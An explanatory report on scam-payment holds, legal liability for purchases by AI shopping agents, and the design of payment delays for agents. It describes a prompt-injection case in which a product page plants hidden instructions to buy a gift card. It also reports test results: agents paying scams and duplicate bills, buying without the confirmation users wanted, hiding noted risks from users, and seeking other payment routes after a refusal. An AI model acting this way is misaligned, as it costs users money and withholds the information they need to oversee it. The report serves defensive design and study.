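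The calculation leaves out the cost to honest customers of delays and extra checks. Before the rules took effect, the payments regulator estimated this cost at £6 million to £25 million a year. If it were included, the final range would run from a £29 million loss to a £2 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the policies probably did more good than harm, because fraud might otherwise have grown and victims suffer distress even when they get their money back. That may well be right, but the measured benefits alone do not show it.

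Firms told Frontier Economics that they now ask more questions and freeze more payments. Without comparable figures on holds or false alarms, the evidence on how this affects legitimate payments is mostly anecdotal. One firm warned that stopping a business's payment could leave its staff unpaid. A provider of open-banking payments reported that the share of purchases completed fell by about 10 percentage points after a bank began requiring a card reader for first payments to a merchant. Britain's financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays, but most customers whose payments arrive two days late probably don't complain to it.

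### Stronger ways to test a hold

Frontier Economics had no comparison group because the reimbursement rules took effect at every firm at about the same time. A regulator could create one by randomly choosing which banks start using a new kind of hold in January and which start in July. Suppose that over those six months scam losses per £1 million of payments fall from £180 to £130 at the early banks and from £170 to £150 at the later ones. Losses at the early banks would probably have fallen by about £20 without the hold, as they did at the later banks, so the estimated effect is a reduction of £50 minus £20, or £30 per £1 million.

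This estimate would be too high if criminals moved from the early banks to the later ones. Criminals may have switched exchanges in a similar way when three Korean exchanges dropped their withdrawal delays in different months. Britain also has too few large banks for a reliable lottery, since only six of the banks that had signed the old code carry more than 5 percent of Faster Payments each. It would be better for each bank to introduce the hold for randomly chosen groups of customers. This would provide thousands of comparisons, and criminals would find it hard to tell which customers had the extra protection.

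Banks could also choose at random which borderline payments to hold longer. Because the 2024 law requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, a lawful trial would start with payments that meet this test but that staff are unsure whether to refuse. For half of these, the bank would use the extra days to reach the customer, their family or the police. For the other half, it would make or refuse the payment by the old deadline. The bank should promise to refund any victim in the second group in full, and end the trial early if that group clearly loses more.

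A trial can be much smaller if it tests only alerts instead of all payments. Suppose 15 percent of borderline alerts would end in a loss under the old deadline and 10 percent with the longer hold. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the bank would need about 700 alerts in each group. If it tested ordinary payments, of which about 1 in 10,000 is a scam, detecting the same one-third reduction would take about 1.2 million payments in each group.

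A bank that is unwilling to assign holds at random can compare payments just above its risk-score cutoff for a hold with those just below. If the cutoff is 5 percent, a payment that scores 5.1 percent is much like one that scores 4.9 percent, so a sharp difference in losses between the two groups would probably come from the hold. This tests only payments near the cutoff, and the hold may work differently for the most suspicious ones.

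All these designs require data on what customers do outside the bank that held the payment. Even the data for the Frontier Economics evaluation showed repeat claims only when a customer made them to the same firm. Pay.UK could in principle check whether someone whose bank refused a payment soon sent money to the same payee from an account at another firm, but it would need legal authority and a way to match people without exposing their other transactions.

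Such a check would miss a victim who paid a different mule account, used a card or withdrew cash. Researchers could ask a sample of customers six months later what they did after the refusal. Some will still believe the scammer and report that nothing went wrong, so researchers should look again for fraud claims a year or more after that.

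## How AI agents pay and who bears a mistaken purchase

In the payments described so far, either the account holder or a thief gave the order. An AI agent, an AI system that acts on a user's behalf without the user performing each step, makes a third case possible. The user gives the agent permission to spend her money, and it makes a purchase she neither wanted nor approved. Existing law has no separate category for this.

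### From request to settlement

On November 13, 2026, OpenAI opened a payment service for agents to American subscribers on its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase and says businesses can accept the payments with their existing systems.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a coffee grinder under $150, and it finds one for $140. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the ChatGPT wallet shows her the items, the total and the card, and she approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then supplies a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiration date. The shop charges her real card through the token, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real card's details. The purchase takes as long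 to settle as any other card purchase.

She has therefore authorized this exact purchase. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's terms, her approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details she saw, and the wallet asks again if an important detail changes. She has a chance to notice if the agent has picked the wrong grinder, but if she approves it without looking, the record will help the shop show that she agreed.

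OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). An agent could then buy the grinder when the price drops at 3 a.m., while she is asleep. Since she wouldn't be awake to approve the purchase, the shop and the bank would rely on a payment mandate, a recorded permission stating what the agent may buy, from whom and up to what amount.

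Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for such mandates. Chargeflow describes a checkout mandate, which records the purchase details and the user's consent, and a payment mandate, which approves a specific amount. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that digital signatures tie the purchase to what the user asked for, which makes it harder for an attacker to alter the order on its way to the shop.

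The table compares a delegated card purchase with a purchase in a stablecoin, a crypto token designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The stablecoin purchase uses x402, a protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase that lets a website request payment from a visiting program.

| Step | Card network | Stablecoin over x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The user permits one grinder, under $150, within two weeks. | She can use a similar mandate, or only limit what the wallet may spend. |
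| Credential | The network issues a token tied to this agent and use. | The agent can sign payments from a crypto wallet. |
| Merchant's check | The shop verifies that the network has approved the agent. | The website states its price and checks that the payment is valid. |
| Authorization | The card's issuer approves or refuses the payment. | The wallet's software applies any limits she has set. |
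| Settlement | Usually one to three business days after the shop captures the payment | Almost immediately |
| After a mistake | She can return the goods, or the issuer may be able to file a chargeback. | She depends on the seller for a refund. |

Merchants need this check because a shopping agent can look like a malicious bot. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lets merchants recognize agents that Visa has approved. FBT Gibbons describes three parts to the check: a signature showing that the network has approved the agent, an item linking the agent to an existing customer, and a digital fingerprint of the payment credentials. If the agent tries to spend more than the user allowed, the protocol rejects the payment before authorization and keeps a record of the attempt.

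Older card rules don't fit purchases made by AI agents well. They distinguish between purchases a customer makes herself and charges a merchant makes with her earlier permission, such as a subscription. An agent buying from a shop she has never visited fits neither category. If the issuer treats her as present, it may ask for a texted passcode or a fingerprint that the agent cannot supply. If the issuer treats the purchase as a charge made by the merchant, it needs a link to an earlier transaction that never took place.

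### What is available now

Agents can already pay real merchants, but mostly in trials or with a person approving each purchase. In Visa's Agentic Ready program, banks test agents' purchases with live cards. Visa reports completed transactions in Europe, each linked to a verified user's explicit instruction. In March 2026, Mastercard and Santander completed what they called Europe's first live end-to-end agent payment within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect gives businesses a single connection to several agent protocols. It was in a pilot with selected partners in April, according to Visa (2026), and Chargeflow still listed it as a pilot in November.

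Some consumer services have already failed. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* says that OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout "flopped". OpenAI dropped it in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects people to approve most agents' purchases at first.

### Where a mistake can pass every check

An International Monetary Fund note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, divides an agent's payment into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent interprets the request, compares products and proposes a purchase. In the authorization layer, software applies fixed rules to decide whether the purchase fits the mandate. The settlement layer then moves the money without reinterpreting the order.

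The framework separates the layers because an AI model can give different answers to the same request, while a payment system has to apply its rules the same way every time. The agent can search however it is able to, but it cannot approve a $210 grinder when the limit is $150. The framework is a design principle and does not describe every existing system.

Fixed rules catch only purchases that depart from the mandate. If the user wanted a grinder for espresso but said only "a coffee grinder", the rules will allow a $140 machine that cannot grind finely enough. The mandate itself can also be wrong, because the intent layer has to turn ordinary language into structured instructions. If the agent records "two grinders" when the user asked for one, the authorization layer will approve two. The user can catch the error only by reading the mandate before signing it.

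### Four kinds of failure

Under American law, how much a customer can lose on a mistaken purchase depends largely on whether she authorized it. If she did not, federal law typically limits her loss to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Card networks usually reduce this to zero. If the purchase counts as authorized, she may owe the full price unless she can return the goods or has another reason to dispute the charge.

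Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's analysis, applies the existing rules to agents. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards, a payment is presumed authorized if the customer gave the agent her credentials, even if the payment went beyond what she intended. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, authorization depends on whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that others could reasonably believe the agent had permission.

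These rules assume that the agent is a person. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) finds no legally recognized framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent that lacks legal personality. The table therefore gives the likely answers under American rules, not settled law.

| What goes wrong | Is the payment authorized? | Is a chargeback available? |
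|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request. | Probably | Doubtful if the shop delivered what the agent ordered |
| The agent exceeds its mandate. | Probably on a debit card; arguable on a credit card | Possibly, with the mandate as evidence |
| A dishonest seller misleads the agent. | Yes | Yes, if the goods are missing or not as described |
| The agent follows instructions planted in a page. | Unclear | Possibly, as fraud |

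FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that misreads a customer's request for a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at twice the price. The payment is probably authorized, because the customer gave the agent access and told it to buy a filter. If the shop sent the filter it advertised, it also has a good defense against a claim that the goods were not as described. The customer's most practical remedy is to return the filter.

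A credit card gives a customer somewhat more protection, because Regulation Z also lets her dispute charges for goods she did not accept. This could help a customer whose agent made a real mistake, but Goodwin warns that customers who merely dislike an agent's choice may also use the rule, and that the merchant would usually bear the loss.

Some misunderstandings come from details the user never thought to mention. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user stated but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a usable connection was an implied condition, but the airline sold the ticket the agent ordered, so she has a stronger complaint against the agent's provider than against the airline.

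A mistake is easier to prove when the agent exceeds its mandate. If the mandate sets a limit of $150 and the charge is $210, nobody has to work out what the user meant. On a debit card, she may still bear the loss because she gave the agent her credentials. On a credit card, a mandate that the shop could read might help her, since the shop could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent was allowed to spend $210. If she withdraws the agent's permission, Goodwin says she remains responsible for its payments until her bank has notice, unless the bank breached its own security procedures.

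The existing system works best when the seller is dishonest. If the grinder never arrives, the customer's bank can file an ordinary chargeback for missing goods, whether a person or an agent chose the fake shop. But there could be more victims than with human shoppers. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that agents built on similar models may behave alike, so a listing that fools one may fool many.

Planted instructions (prompt injection) are the hardest case to classify. Suppose a product page contains hidden text telling agents to buy a $100 gift card and email the code to an address. A user who approves each purchase would see the gift card in the basket. A mandate to buy one grinder should also block the purchase, but a mandate for "household shopping up to $500 a month" might not.

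The payment then resembles both of the GAO's examples, the hacked account and the victim who pays for fake car repairs. The criminal caused the payment without the user's knowledge, as a hacker would. But he did so by deceiving an agent to which she had given her credentials, so the bank can argue that she authorized it. Davidovic and Tourpe note that it is hard under existing rules to distinguish unauthorized use from the user's own negligence when an agent's error misdirects money. A claim of non-delivery would fail because the shop supplied the gift card, so her refund would depend on whether the bank accepts that the payment was fraudulent.

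Businesses may have less protection. Fortune describes a Mastercard plan in which a coffee shop's agent buys web and advertising services for a product launch. Goodwin explains that if such an agent pays by bank transfer, the payment order generally binds the business, even if nobody authorized it, as long as the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

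### When the agent pays in stablecoins

None of the chargebacks in the table applies to a payment over x402. The website returns a standard web code meaning "Payment Required", the agent sends a signed payment, and the money moves almost immediately. FBT Gibbons notes that some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but most do so only at the request of a court or the police, so a customer whose agent bought the wrong filter cannot use that process.

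The user may not know that she has given up this protection. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group for retail banks, warns that an agent looking for the lowest price might choose a payment method with lower fees and fewer safeguards. To avoid card fees, a seller might offer the $140 grinder for $137 in stablecoins. If the agent accepted, it would save her $3 but give up her chance of recovering her money if the grinder never came. The saving is worthwhile only if the risk of losing the money is below about 2 percent. The loss of protection is real, though banks have a reason to stress it because they earn much of the card fees.

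Limits can still make a stablecoin payment reasonably safe. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* notes that developers can cap how much and how fast an agent spends directly in code. If a wallet holds $20 and the agent uses it to buy articles for a few cents each, the user can lose at most $20. A chargeback would be little use for such purchases anyway, since processing it would cost the bank far more than the sum in dispute. A cap gives less protection when the agent is buying a $2,000 holiday, because it has to be high enough that the user could lose the full $2,000.

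### Who should pay

Visa starts from the position that agents' purchases should follow the same basic dispute rules as other purchases. Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, told Global News that the questions are whether the consumer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He said the approach might change if the consumer and merchant both did their part and something still went wrong. Many agent errors fit that description. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing dispute rules specifically for agents.

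Visa appears to have placed much of the responsibility on the cardholder. FBT Gibbons says that Visa's rules have addressed agents since April 2026, while Mastercard's public transaction rules do not mention them. Chargeflow reports that rule 4.1.23.10 in Visa's October 24 rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for a registered agent provider's actions, as if she had made the payment herself. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* instead lists a "cardholder responsibility acknowledgment" among Visa's requirements, which could mean only that the cardholder must accept this responsibility beforehand. Both accounts are secondhand, and the difference matters to a customer who was never asked to accept it.

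On Chargeflow's reading, the rule would weaken a customer's claim that she never authorized an agent's purchase, but not a claim that the goods never arrived. A card network's rule also cannot remove her rights under federal law. According to Chargeflow, the rules require the agent to buy within the customer's criteria but set no separate procedure for disputes over purchases that fall outside them.

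American Express promises in *The next generation of commerce* that "in the future" it will protect eligible American credit card customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered with the company and must have sent it the customer's authenticated request. The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. The protection covers the full price and other reasonable costs that result directly from the error, but American Express can change the terms at any time.

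The promise works best for requests that someone can check. If a customer asks for a black desk under $400 and the agent buys a white one, the purchase clearly doesn't match her request. The company may reject claims based on words such as "best" or "really nice". The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of asking an agent to buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. American Express could verify the price but not whether the laptop was the best choice, and that judgment is the main reason to use an agent. Goodwin's airline passenger might also get nothing, because her ticket met every condition she had stated.

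Banks expect customers to come to them when an agent makes a mistake, whoever caused it. The Consumer Bankers Association considers immediate changes to the law unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. It suggests private rules that would bind AI developers, merchants and banks. PPC Land reports that banks are particularly worried about disputes over what a customer meant, because a conversation with an agent leaves a less clear record than a button click.

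Merchants complain that they may pay for an error they neither made nor could have seen. Worldpay, which processes merchants' payments, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that responsibility remains largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud. According to Chargeflow, the card's issuer typically bears fraud losses when a verified agent pays with an authenticated token, but the merchant pays by default in most other disputes. The merchant may also lack the evidence it would use against a human customer, because the internet address and device belong to the agent's platform. Goodwin says large merchants can shift some of the risk to the platform by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

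An AI platform decides how its agent interprets a request, but card rules do not make the platform pay for a chargeback. Under OpenAI's terms, as Chargeflow describes them, the company does not decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. If platforms had to bear part of the loss from their agents' provable errors, they would have a direct financial reason to reduce them, much as payees' banks did under Britain's reimbursement rules. Making platforms cover every regretted purchase would go too far, because they would also pay for users' vague requests and changes of mind.

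Consumer groups' views are harder to establish. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America took part in the symposium behind the bankers' paper, but the paper does not attribute opinions to participants or claim their endorsement. The paper acknowledges that customers may be liable for costly mistakes by their agents.

The European Commission has proposed rules on consent to agents' purchases, but not on who bears the loss from a mistaken one. According to Chargeflow, the Digital Fairness Act, proposed on November 11, 2026, would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract an agent makes, only those that meet set limits, or none. An agent's provider would have to disclose conflicts of interest with a merchant and get the consumer's confirmation. Sellers could then no longer secretly pay agents to prefer their products, a practice that an accurate mandate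 would not reveal.

### Disputes and forecasts

According to Chargeflow, there is no public dispute rate for agents' purchases, so there is no good basis for comparing agents' mistakes with those of human shoppers. Agents were still making few purchases in April, when Luke Gebb of American Express told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agent shopping as transactions.

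Forecasts are much larger, but they cover more than purchases made by agents. EMARKETER's *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT* predicts that American online sales through AI platforms will pass $20 billion in 2026 and reach $144 billion within three years. It also says that true agentic commerce is largely unavailable to consumers, so most of the $20 billion must come from people who shop on an AI platform but make the purchase themselves.

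A merchant can estimate how many disputes over agents' orders it could tolerate. Suppose customers dispute 0.6 percent of its ordinary orders, and agents place a fifth of all orders. The overall rate would reach 1.5 percent if customers disputed about 5 percent of the agents' orders, more than eight times the ordinary rate. Visa begins to treat larger merchants' disputes as excessive at 1.5 percent, though its own calculation also counts fraud reports and allows some exclusions. A small shop that attracts many agents would have to track their orders separately to know whether it was getting close to that level.

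## Designing delays for payments made by AI agents

No field evidence yet shows whether delaying an AI agent's payments reduces losses, so designers have to rely on both what banks have learned from delaying people's payments and tests of how agents spend money.

### How agents lose money in tests

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites so that nobody could lose real money on them. Agents running on six AI models tried to carry out ordinary requests on these sites, such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, the agents made the payment or took another harmful step on 11 to 35 percent of the sites. They went through with 28 percent of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2 percent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a crypto wallet.

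Real losses could be lower, because most of the six models were their makers' cheaper ones and stronger models may do better. Losses could also be higher, because every rebuilt site showed some sign of the fraud before the agent paid, while a fake shop outside the test may show none until the goods fail to arrive.

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 buying tasks each, with real stablecoins and simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once. The most effective trap was a second bill for data the agent had already bought, which agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such bills it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine, so the right amount of delay may depend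 on the model. The purchases cost cents or less, and the researchers' company runs the service the models worked through.

Agents also make mistakes when nobody is cheating. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), shopping agents built on freely downloadable models filled the cart exactly right in 30 to 57 percent of tasks. People make mistakes too. *SusBench* (2025) tested 29 people and five agents on websites with manipulative designs. The people avoided 67.5 percent of the tricks, and the best agent avoided 68.3 percent.

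### Why waiting alone does little

A pause can help a frightened customer because the fear may fade, but an agent that reads the same page with the same instructions 12 hours later will probably make the same purchase. When Wu and colleagues told agents that their payments were real and irreversible, the share of scams that succeeded fell by only 1 percentage point. A one-sentence warning that some websites might be scams reduced that share by 24 points and reduced task completion on honest sites by 3 points. When the researchers asked the agents whether a site was a scam, they recognized 97 percent of the scams, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them.

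A provider can ask that question in seconds. Before a payment leaves, it could have a second model examine the shop, without giving that model a purchase to complete. In the same test, the models wrongly called about 4 percent of 53 honest sites scams, on average. If 1 in 1,000 shops that agents visit were fraudulent, such a check would flag about 40 honest shops for each scam. The check is accurate enough to justify asking the user about a large payment, but not to justify refusing every payment the model flags.

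A delay of hours helps only if it brings in a person or new information. A misled agent may vouch for a payment just as a coached customer does, but the scammer has usually never spoken to the agent's user. Like the woman in Singapore whose account a thief took over while she slept, the user does not know about the payment and has no reason to defend it when she finds out. A delay is therefore more useful for agent payments than for payments by coached customers, unless the scammer deceived the user first and she told the agent to pay.

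An agent can also plan for a hold by adding a new payee days before a payment is due, so that the hold doesn't make the payment late. But if a payment is refused, the agent may try another way to make it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after being denied permission. If a bank holds an agent's transfer to a fake shop, the agent might pay the shop by card or in stablecoins instead. A refusal should therefore block the payee across all the agent's payment methods, though the agent's provider may be the only party that can see them all.

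### What should trigger a wait

Banks' experience with account takeovers supports delaying payments to new payees, since a fake shop or a mule account is usually one the user has never paid. But this delay wouldn't catch duplicate bills from a familiar seller. Software can catch those without a delay by comparing each bill with past receipts and the listed price, as Chen and colleagues recommend. In their test, duplicate payments and payments above the listed price were the main cause of 110 of the 175 failed tasks.

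Raising an agent's spending limit should also trigger a delay, and the agent should not be able to approve the increase itself. Reductions can take effect immediately, as they do at DBS. A running total of payments helps catch large payments split into small ones, which an agent can do much faster than a person can.

Users also care whether they can undo a purchase. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to imagine they had delegated a purchase and to choose between not buying, confirming first and buying automatically. Their answers depended on product information, the return policy, the price and time pressure. They most often chose to confirm first. Sixteen AI models often bought anyway, even when their output noted that important product information was missing.

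The participants disagreed about where to draw the line, so one setting will not suit everyone. A simple program could learn much of where a person drew the line from 30 to 40 of their answers, but what it learned about clothes did not apply to hotels. The participants were playing a role and had no money at stake.

A rule that holds payments only for nonrefundable purchases depends on knowing the refund terms. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) examined four merchants in depth and found that all of them left either the total price or a refund term unclear on their pages. An agent should treat a purchase as nonrefundable if its refund terms are unclear.

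### An agent that makes 200 payments a month

This example compares the triggers using invented numbers. In a month, an agent makes 190 payments of $20 to existing payees and 10 payments of $50 to new ones, or about $143 a day. The account never holds more than $2,000. The running-total rule holds any payment that would bring 24-hour spending above $300. Honest spending would exceed that limit on three days a month, and each time the rule would delay two payments and send the user one prompt.

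The last column is based on the assumptions that the agent tries to pay $120 to a fake shop on an average day, and that the user refuses 10 percent of bad payments if she gets 200 prompts a month and 60 percent if she gets 13 or fewer.

| Rule | Prompts a month | Honest payments delayed | Most a fraudster can take in a day without a prompt | Expected loss to the fake shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every payment | 200 | 200 | $0 | $108 |
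| Hold payments to new payees | 10 | 10 | $2,000, through an existing payee | $48 |
| Hold above $300 in 24 hours | 3 | 6 | $300 | $120 |
| Hold both new payees and payments above $300 | Up to 13 | Up to 16 | $300, through an existing payee | $48 |

Under these assumptions, holding every payment loses more money to the fake shop than holding 10 payments does, although it would be safest if the user read every prompt. The running-total rule doesn't hold the fake shop's $120 payment because it brings the total from $143 to only $263, below the $300 limit. Combining this rule with holds on new payees produces up to three more prompts than holding new payees alone, but reduces the most a dishonest existing payee could take in a day from $2,000 to $300.

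The result depends on how carefully users read prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If those two rates applied to the example, the expected loss would be $114 with every payment held and about $100 with only new payees held, a difference of just $14.

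The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a $120 bill from an unfamiliar shop is easier to judge than a computer command. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more careful. In the paper's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action, while others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

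The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they also lowered the share of unwanted actions blocked by 20 percentage points. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules. The 60 percent in the example may therefore be optimistic, and a designer should test it before relying on it.

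### Who receives the question

Under Singapore's rule for rapidly drained accounts, notice of a held transfer appears on the channel the customer used to make it, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore. This works when the customer makes the transfer personally. If an AI agent made the transfer, the notice may reach only the agent, which could then confirm its own payment.

British rules offer a near precedent, because the FCA expects banks to treat orders from open-banking firms like the customer's own. If the same applied to agents, banks would use the same test for suspicion and the same hold, and would notify the payer. But an open-banking customer usually approves each payment herself, whereas an agent may pay while its user is asleep. The bank also only has to send the notice "in an agreed manner". If the user has agreed to receive bank messages by email and her agent manages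 her inbox, she may never see it.

The question therefore has to reach the person through a channel that the agent cannot read or answer, such as a phone call or an app that requires her face or fingerprint. The bank should also write the question from its own records. In one *ScamWorld* run, an agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner but paid it anyway, even though, according to the website, it would not count toward the rent. Wu and colleagues examined 220 deceived runs in which the agent had noted a specific risk shortly before it acted and had written a message with its final step. In 164 of them, the risk appeared in the model's internal reasoning but in none of its messages.

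If the agent writes the prompt, the user may see only "Rental deposit, $150". The bank can add that the user has never paid this person and that the payment is hard to reverse. The bank should also avoid presenting the agent's choice as the only option. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human supervision helped agents avoid manipulative designs, but supervisors focused on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the tricks around it.

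Users may give more attention to one question about a whole order than to separate questions about each payment. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39 percent of the plans its coding agent proposes, but only 3 percent of its requests for individual permissions. Some surely reject plans because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, a user is more likely to think about "six items from three shops, $240 in total" than about six separate prompts.

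### If the user does not answer

Singapore's banks release a held transfer after 24 hours if the customer does nothing. This is reasonable when she ordered it herself, because her silence suggests that she still wants it. When an agent ordered it, she may be silent because she does not know about it.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' payments, takes the opposite approach. An action that breaks the user's rules goes to her for review, and the system rejects it if she doesn't answer within a set time, 30 minutes by default. That deadline is too short for an agent that shops around the clock. If the user sleeps for eight hours and requests for review arrive evenly over 24 hours, about 31 percent of them would expire before she woke.

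A better default would depend on the payment. Canceling a first payment to an unknown shop usually does little harm, because the agent can order again after the user wakes up. If a running total triggers a hold on rent to a landlord the user has paid for years, canceling the payment could cost her a late fee, so the bank should release it after a day. No trial has compared these defaults for agents. Under either default, the bank should tell the agent that the payment is on hold and when the hold ends, so that the agent does not assume the payment failed.

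### Canceling a payment already on its way

Pausing an agent may not stop a payment it has already requested, though a user who discovers a mistake may assume that it does. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. The payment provider does not reply in time, so the business pauses the agent. But the request may still be in the provider's queue, and the payment can go through minutes later. The business has to find out which payments have already taken place and whether any permission it has already given can still lead to another. The proposed system therefore records every payment before permitting it.

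Cancellations also take time to process. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) works through a $50,000 trade that has to wait for 64 blocks, the batches in which a blockchain records transactions. The owner withdraws the agent's permission 5 blocks after the agent submits the trade. The withdrawal takes about 20 blocks to become final, so it takes effect at about block 25 and the trade fails. If she acts at block 50, her withdrawal becomes final at about block 70, which is too late. She therefore has about 44 blocks to decide. Similarly, an hour's hold gives a user only 40 minutes if a cancellation takes 20 minutes to process.

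Holds can also lead an agent to pay twice. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates merchants whose records disagree while a customer's payment is pending. If the merchant's software tries to collect the money again under a new reference number and the original payment then goes through, the customer pays twice. Reusing the original number prevents this.

Sharma tested nine simple programs on 321 such cases. One that shipped the goods at the first sign of payment made the right decision in 65.7 percent of cases, but it lost the most money in matched cases where the same early records led to opposite outcomes. A program that waited for confirmation before doing anything irreversible was right 85.4 percent of the time, though it missed delivery deadlines when confirmation came too late. On a smaller set of cases, AI models were right as often as this program but lost about twice as much money.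 A fixed rule against irreversible steps while a payment is pending seems safer than leaving the decision to the model.

### Escrow and refundable stablecoin payments

Stablecoin payments have no chargebacks, but escrow can make them reversible. A third party or a program holds the money until the seller delivers. In 2025, Coinbase and Shopify published an escrow protocol that works much like a card authorization. The buyer's money goes into escrow, and the seller collects it later. If the seller doesn't collect it before the deadline, the buyer can take it back without anyone's help. Some agents' payments already use escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes some x402 payments that go straight to the agent providing a service and others that are held in escrow first.

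*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) adds rules for purchases that the seller delivers later. Suppose an agent books a $300 hotel room, and the hotel will hold the room until 6:00 p.m. The escrow holding the $300 might expire at 5:59, and the hotel would have to confirm the booking by 5:54. If it does, the service's operator releases the money to the hotel; otherwise, the user can reclaim it from 5:59. The five-minute gap leaves time for the payment to become final, so that the hotel does not issue a room while the user can still withdraw the money. If the operator sends the payment too late, it has to pay the hotel itself.

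After the hotel receives the money, the user can still challenge the payment, for example within 24 hours for travel or shipped goods and 72 hours for work at her home. The seller can also make refunds under its own rules for at least 30 days. But 24 hours is very short for a parcel. A fake shop could report that it had shipped a $120 coat and collect the money, and the challenge period would end before the user knew that nothing was coming. Mastercard usually allows challenges until 120 days after the expected delivery date.

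The operator also has to trust the seller's report. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace in which AI agents trade secondhand goods, shows that records of completion can be unreliable. Even after an idealized inspection, 27 percent of the deals agreed under ordinary instructions counted as completed despite failures by the agent under test. In one case, a selling agent had promised the same tablet to two buyers. An escrow that released payments based on such records would pay out money it should have held.

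If the seller has gone, someone still has to pay for refunds. In the proposal by Mohammadkhani and colleagues, the money comes first from the seller's account, then from a reserve and delayed payouts, and finally from the operator's own funds. The operator thus takes on much the same role as the acquirer in a card payment, and it charges a fee for this, 1.5 percent in their worked example. On the $140 coffee grinder, the fee would be $2.10, most of the $3 discount that the seller offered for paying in stablecoins. The three authors work for the company that would operate the service, and they have not yet measured how it performs.

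### Speed, prices and spending caps

People use agents partly to avoid making every decision themselves, and a hold takes away some of that benefit. It can also cost them money. Suppose an agent makes 10 payments a month to new shops, each securing a $5 discount, and two of the discounts expire while the payments wait for the user. The hold then costs $10 a month. In the earlier example, the hold reduced the expected loss from each attempted payment to a fake shop from $120 to $48, saving $72. It would therefore be worthwhile only if the agent tried to pay a fake shop at least once every seven months or so. Nobody knows whether agents do this more or less often than that.

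A designer can avoid much of this problem by delaying the payment instead of the order. The agent reserves the item at the sale price, and the shop waits to collect the payment until the user has had time to object. Card authorization and escrow both allow this. The shop then has to wait for its money, so it may refuse to reserve its last discounted item for a customer who might cancel. Downloads and news articles are harder to delay, but most are cheap enough for a small spending cap to cover.

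Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-value or high-risk payments by agents, but warn that waiting for it could leave a firm short of cash if it has timed its payments to depend on one another. They also say human review is not enough when many failures happen at once. If the same fraudulent listing deceives thousands of agents within a minute, automatic limits have to contain the damage before anyone can read a request for approval.

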